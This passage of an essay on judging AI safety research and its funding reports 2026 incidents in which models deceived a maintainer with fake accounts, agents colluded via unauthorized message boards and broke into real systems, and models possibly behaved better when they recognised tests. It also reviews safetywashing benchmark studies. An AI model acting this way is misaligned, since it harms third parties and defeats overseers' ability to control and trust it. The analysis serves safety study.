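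The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during security tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that the company had meant most of them to work separately, but they found ways to leave each other messages, shared what they discovered and divided up tasks.

| Ability that current models supposedly lack | What happened in July 2026 | What remains unknown |
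|---|---|---|
| Deceiving people over a long period | Mythos 5 kept up its attempt for 34 hours and used several false identities | Whether a model could keep up a deception for months |
| Colluding with other AIs | OpenAI's agents pooled their discoveries and split up work | Whether they could do it well, since they also got in each other's way |
| Keeping the same goal across contexts | Some of OpenAI's agents pursued the same test for days | Whether a model carries a goal from one unrelated task to another |
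| Acting to preserve itself | Neither account describes this as a motive | Whether a model would do so without a prompt that invites it |

The claim that current models can't collude or sustain a deception is therefore out of date. The author's other point is better supported, because the agents were mostly trying to finish tasks that people had given them. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits, so an engineering failure also counts as an alignment failure. The fake accounts caused the maintainer the same problem whether or not the model had goals of its own.

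The author also discounts bad behavior in invented scenarios because the model may only be playing along. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found that playing along can itself be dangerous. When they recreated the July test in simulation, Mythos 5 often concluded for unsound reasons that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, as it had in the real incident. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning treats the situation as simulated.

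Other incidents fit the author's view that current systems are dangerous because they are "messy". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The test's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had given the models access.

None of this shows how often models behave this way elsewhere. UK AISI had removed safeguards that the public versions have, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its limits.

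### Whether companies would pay anyway

Companies pay for much of this work. According to the essay, Apollo Research has persuaded AI companies to pay for its evaluations. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after its own incidents.

But a company with a good reason to look for a problem can still miss it. In late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed agents using an unauthorized message board. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant it was, and the agents built another board within days. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that rely largely on donations, later investigated the models' behavior independently. Philanthropy can therefore pay for an outside check. A company might also buy one, but people would have less reason to trust it if the evaluator needed that company's next contract.

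How much a grant adds depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose a foundation spends $500,000 on a monitoring tool, and there is an 80 percent chance that a company would soon have built one just as good. On average, the grant adds only as much as $100,000 spent on a tool that nobody else would have built. If the chance is 20 percent, that figure rises to $400,000. The essay contains no estimate of this chance, which probably differs a lot between a tool that prevents embarrassing answers and a study that might delay a product.

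It is equally unclear whether safety work speeds up AI. Safer models may sell better, but safety findings can slow a company down. OpenAI delayed some of its most advanced training runs after the July break-in.

### When a safety score mostly measures ability

Two years earlier, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) raised a similar worry. If a safety score goes up whenever models become more capable, companies will improve it even if nobody does any safety research. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested how often safety scores rise with capability in this way. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains. They named grant applications as one cause, since researchers may describe capability work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers.

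The researchers first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, based on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined the tests using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most across the models. This score captured about 71 percent of the variation in the models' results. They scored every safety benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no relation.

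| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives conversational answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | It answers graduate-level science questions, which researchers use to study the supervision of AI | 0.78 |
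| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists attempts to get around its rules | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other.

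Suppose a company trains a larger model and its TruthfulQA score rises from 50 to 65 without any work on truthfulness. A grantee then applies a new method to the larger model and gets 67. The method added 2 points, but it would appear to have added 17 if the grantee compared the result with the old model's score. A funder can avoid this mistake by asking for results with and without the method on the same model. Ren and colleagues doubt that norms like this last once a benchmark becomes popular, and would prefer benchmarks that don't track capability.

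A property that correlates highly with capability can still be worth having, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better. But the correlation suggests that companies will improve the property by making models more capable, so a donor's money may do more elsewhere. Overall risk can rise at the same time, because more capable models also contain more information about weapons. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, either.

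One commenter objected that the more capable models tended to be newer and may have had more safety training, which could explain gains attributed to capability. Ren and colleagues' results for base models, which haven't yet been trained as chat assistants, partly answer this objection. Among those models, TruthfulQA scores still had a correlation of 0.70 with capability.

Including GPQA also seems a little unfair. Researchers who study how people can supervise AI need hard questions, and more capable models will answer more of them correctly. Such experiments test whether a method helps a weaker supervisor catch mistakes, which a model's own score doesn't measure. Ren and colleagues reply that current evaluations don't separate that benefit from general capability.

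The invented lab's test is closest to the jailbreak benchmarks, so in 2024 it would probably not have been a capability test in disguise.

### What later studies found

Newer research supports the general warning but suggests the pattern is less consistent. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and judges whether they were unsafe. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with scores on a general knowledge test, but the share of safe records that a model correctly cleared correlated at only 0.16. Whether R-Judge looks like a capability test therefore depends on how researchers score it.

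R-Judge's official score has another problem. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that produced valid results.

Wang and colleagues also found that small samples can mislead. Among their first seven models, those that were better at clearing safe records were worse at refusing harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64), but this relation disappeared with 18 models. Among 21 models, the more capable ones were somewhat more likely to choose blackmail or leak secrets in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between capability and good behavior). Among 40 models the correlation was only −0.16, though it is unclear from the data whether the relation really weakened. Ren and colleagues' figures should be read with similar caution because they come from 26 models that are now old.

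Some findings suggest that work aimed at safety makes a difference. In Wang and colleagues' data, models of similar capability from different companies differed in safety. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that training aimed at safe behavior reduced vulnerability more than general improvements would predict. In several studies covered by *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more, so companies can't count on greater capability to fix every safety problem.

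A benchmark can be independent of capability and still be a poor measure of harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 percent tested only for known, predefined risks. It also warns that halving a model's score for toxic language doesn't necessarily halve the harm the model does.

### From a test result to a lower risk

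Daily work on AI safety can be many steps removed from reducing the risk of catastrophe. One example is alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model misbehaves when it has the chance. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls such tests "still nascent". They are harder than tests of ability because they have to establish what a model will do as well as what it can do.

A good result is also harder to interpret than a bad one. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that most AI research shows that a system can do something, while safety research has to show that a system won't. If a model creates a fake account in a single test, that proves it can, but a thousand tests in which it doesn't could still have missed the situation in which it would.

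| Link | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Other researchers can reproduce the result | Some. Järviniemi and colleagues saw Mythos 5 attack again in simulation, but Navaie found no independent check of the main claim in any of ten alignment papers |
| The model behaves the same way outside the test | Mixed. Mythos 5 attacked both simulated and real targets, but a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it |
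| The result also holds for more capable models | Weak. Wang and colleagues' estimates changed as they added models |
| Developers act on the result | Some. OpenAI delayed training and tightened its safeguards, but only after a real break-in |
| The remedy changes the model's conduct, and not only its test score | Disputed |
| Better conduct makes a catastrophe less likely | No direct evidence |

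Navaie's sample was a pilot of ten papers coded by one person, and only three were about red-teaming or safety evaluation. Even so, the results suggest that independent checks are uncommon.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they realized they were being tested. A developer may have made an AI safe or only made it good at hiding what it does. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* calls this "the Lance Armstrong problem", after the cyclist who passed drug tests while doping.

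The last link depends partly on other safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether alignment techniques fail independently or for the same reasons. Suppose an evaluation and a monitoring system each miss 20 percent of dangerous behavior. Only 4 percent gets past both if their failures are independent, but 20 percent does if they miss the same behavior, in which case the second safeguard adds no protection.

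If each of the six links had a 70 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones did, the whole chain would have about a 12 percent chance of holding. That might still justify a grant, because the stakes are high. But an evaluation group that reports only that others reproduced its results has addressed only the first link.

### When people disagree about the risk

People can more easily distinguish between a failed method, an untested bet and a reasonable proxy when they agree on what they are trying to prevent. With the aid organization's toilets, everyone knew what illness was, but people who worry about an AI catastrophe often have quite different events in mind.

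The invented lab's test measures whether disguised requests get through, so it will seem a sensible proxy to someone who expects terrorists to use AI to make a biological weapon. Someone who expects an AI to deceive its developers and take control may think it almost irrelevant. Ren and colleagues describe an extreme version of this second view, in which misuse is a distraction because powerful AI would kill everyone no matter who built it.

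Suppose both people agree that the lab's work would cut the risk from misuse by a tenth. One thinks misuse accounts for 60 percent of the total risk, so the work would cut the total by 6 percent. The other puts misuse at 5 percent, so the work would cut the total by half a percent. Their estimates of what the lab achieves differ by a factor of 12.

They may not even agree that the lab works on AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses a simple definition that includes any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. By that definition, making today's products safer counts, even if it has nothing to do with extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that this definition conflicts with some of the ways AI safety researchers and organizations talk about their field.

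New evidence can narrow the gap between safety work and the risk it names. Anyone who dismissed tests for deception because they thought models couldn't sustain it has reason to take those tests more seriously after the incidents of July 2026. But the incidents don't show whether the worst danger will come from a model that deceives people, a person who misuses a model, or something nobody has thought of.

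Before it takes the money, the lab can at least say which danger its test addresses. If the foundation knew that the test addressed misuse and funded it for that reason, a critic who worries more about AI deception is objecting to the foundation's priorities. If the lab said only that it was reducing existential risk, the critic can fairly ask how the test does that.
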